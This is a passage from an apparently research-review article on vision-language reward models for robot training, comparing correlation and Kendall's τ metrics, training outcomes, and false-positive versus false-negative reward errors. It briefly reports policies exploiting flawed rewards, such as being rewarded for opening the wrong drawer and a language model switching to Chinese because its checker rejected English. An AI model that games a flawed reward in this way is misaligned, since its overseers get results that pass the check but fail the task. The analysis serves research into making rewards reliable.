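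A second metric, Kendall's τ, measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Robometer had a τ of 0.64, which would mean about 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. RoboReward had a τ between 0.47 and 0.50.

A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. When Robometer was trained on time labels alone, its correlation with time was 0.93, but its τ was 0.31. Also training it to predict which of two attempts was better, with failed attempts included, doubled τ to 0.64 and barely changed the correlation.

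### Accuracy on videos and usefulness in training

Some evidence suggests that more accurate models make better rewards. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks using versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the model's accuracy and the policies' success. They also compared rewards from their model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and a person on a real arm. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50% with their model, 10% with Gemini and 75% with the person. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with their model, 45% with Gemini and 90% with the person.

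Liang and colleagues also found that rewards from their more accurate model, Robometer, produced better policies. On a real task, Robometer's rewards raised π₀'s success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

These results came from policies that could already do the task sometimes. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. The table compares those policies' success rates with the two measures from Robometer's evaluation.

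| Reward | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Success when training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 | 4.5% |
| RoboReward | 0.88 | 0.47–0.50 | 8.1% |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 4.4% |
| Sparse task reward | – | – | 8.8% |

Among these models, the one most accurate on recorded videos gave the lowest success rate when used for training. Of five visual progress rewards, only SOLE-R1 beat the sparse reward, with a success rate of 11.8%. The tasks were learnable, since training with the benchmarks' own rewards reached 67.0%. Demonstration videos rarely show the states that a policy trained from scratch visits early on, which probably explains much of the difference from the results with π₀.

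In RoboStep, another model divides the task into steps and writes a reward for each, and the vision-language model only checks whether the current step is complete. The success rate rose to 49.0%. But the rewards within each step rely on positions from the simulator, which the five visual rewards did not use, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole increase came from checking steps.

Average accuracy can also hide the one kind of error that training amplifies. In the drawer task, Robometer could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures, but its overall accuracy stayed high because these made up only 17% of failures and it scored successes above the other failures 91% of the time. A benchmark with few convincing failures therefore overstates how safe a reward is.

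RoboReward had the same weakness. It gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, and training on it raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, and Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

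### False positives and false negatives

Most experiments find that rewarding failures harms learning more than not rewarding successes. Huang and colleagues compared the two errors by altering an otherwise correct reward. One version omitted the reward at some subgoals, while the other kept every subgoal reward but added a small one-time reward of 0.1 in some other places. The added rewards harmed learning more. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it shows that overestimates loosen an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of optimal, and a looser bound doesn't prove slower learning.

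Zhang and colleagues directly varied the error rates of RoboStep's checker. The success rate was 94.0% with no errors, 66.0% when the checker rejected 30% of finished steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones.

Repeated checks help explain the difference. If each check has an independent 30% chance of rejecting a finished step, three checks all reject it only 2.7% of the time. If each check has the same chance of accepting an unfinished step, at least one of the three accepts it 65.7% of the time. Checking more often therefore reduces the harm from false negatives but increases the harm from false positives. In one group of tasks, the success rate was 12.7% when the model checked every 16 steps and 31.4% when it checked every 128.

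This argument depends on errors being independent. If the gripper always hides the mug at the end of a successful push, the hundredth check will miss the success just as the first did. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added random errors to a success detector while robots were carrying out tasks, not learning. Errors in 10% of checks did no harm, and at higher rates false positives were much more damaging than false negatives. But the paper notes that these errors were independent, and a real detector may miss the same success repeatedly.

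*Checking the Checkers* reports that, in language models, persistent false negatives slow early learning and lower the final result, and that a checker that rejects a whole category of correct answers can stop progress altogether. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

The balance also depends on which errors are common. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) trained agents on outcomes predicted by a model. Correcting false successes raised the agents' success rate from 45.0% to 60.5%, while correcting false failures raised it to 52.5%. But false successes were at least 2.9 times as frequent as false failures, so the larger gain doesn't show that each false success did more harm. In another environment, false failures were more common.

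Some false negatives may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can get stuck for a long time on outputs with mediocre rewards, and that scoring those outputs too low can prevent this. Giving too low a score to a mug resting just short of the coaster may help in the same way, though the proof concerns rewards for complete outputs, as in language models.

Huang and colleagues responded to false positives by making the reward rarer. Their agent receives it once per instruction, only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and the reward shrinks if that instruction has triggered rewards too often. In Montezuma's Revenge, the better of the two scores with this reward and a novelty bonus was 0.279, compared with 0.174 for the novelty bonus alone. In Crafter, a survival game, the novelty bonus alone scored 19.7, and adding the corrected similarity reward lowered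 the score to 13.1 at best.
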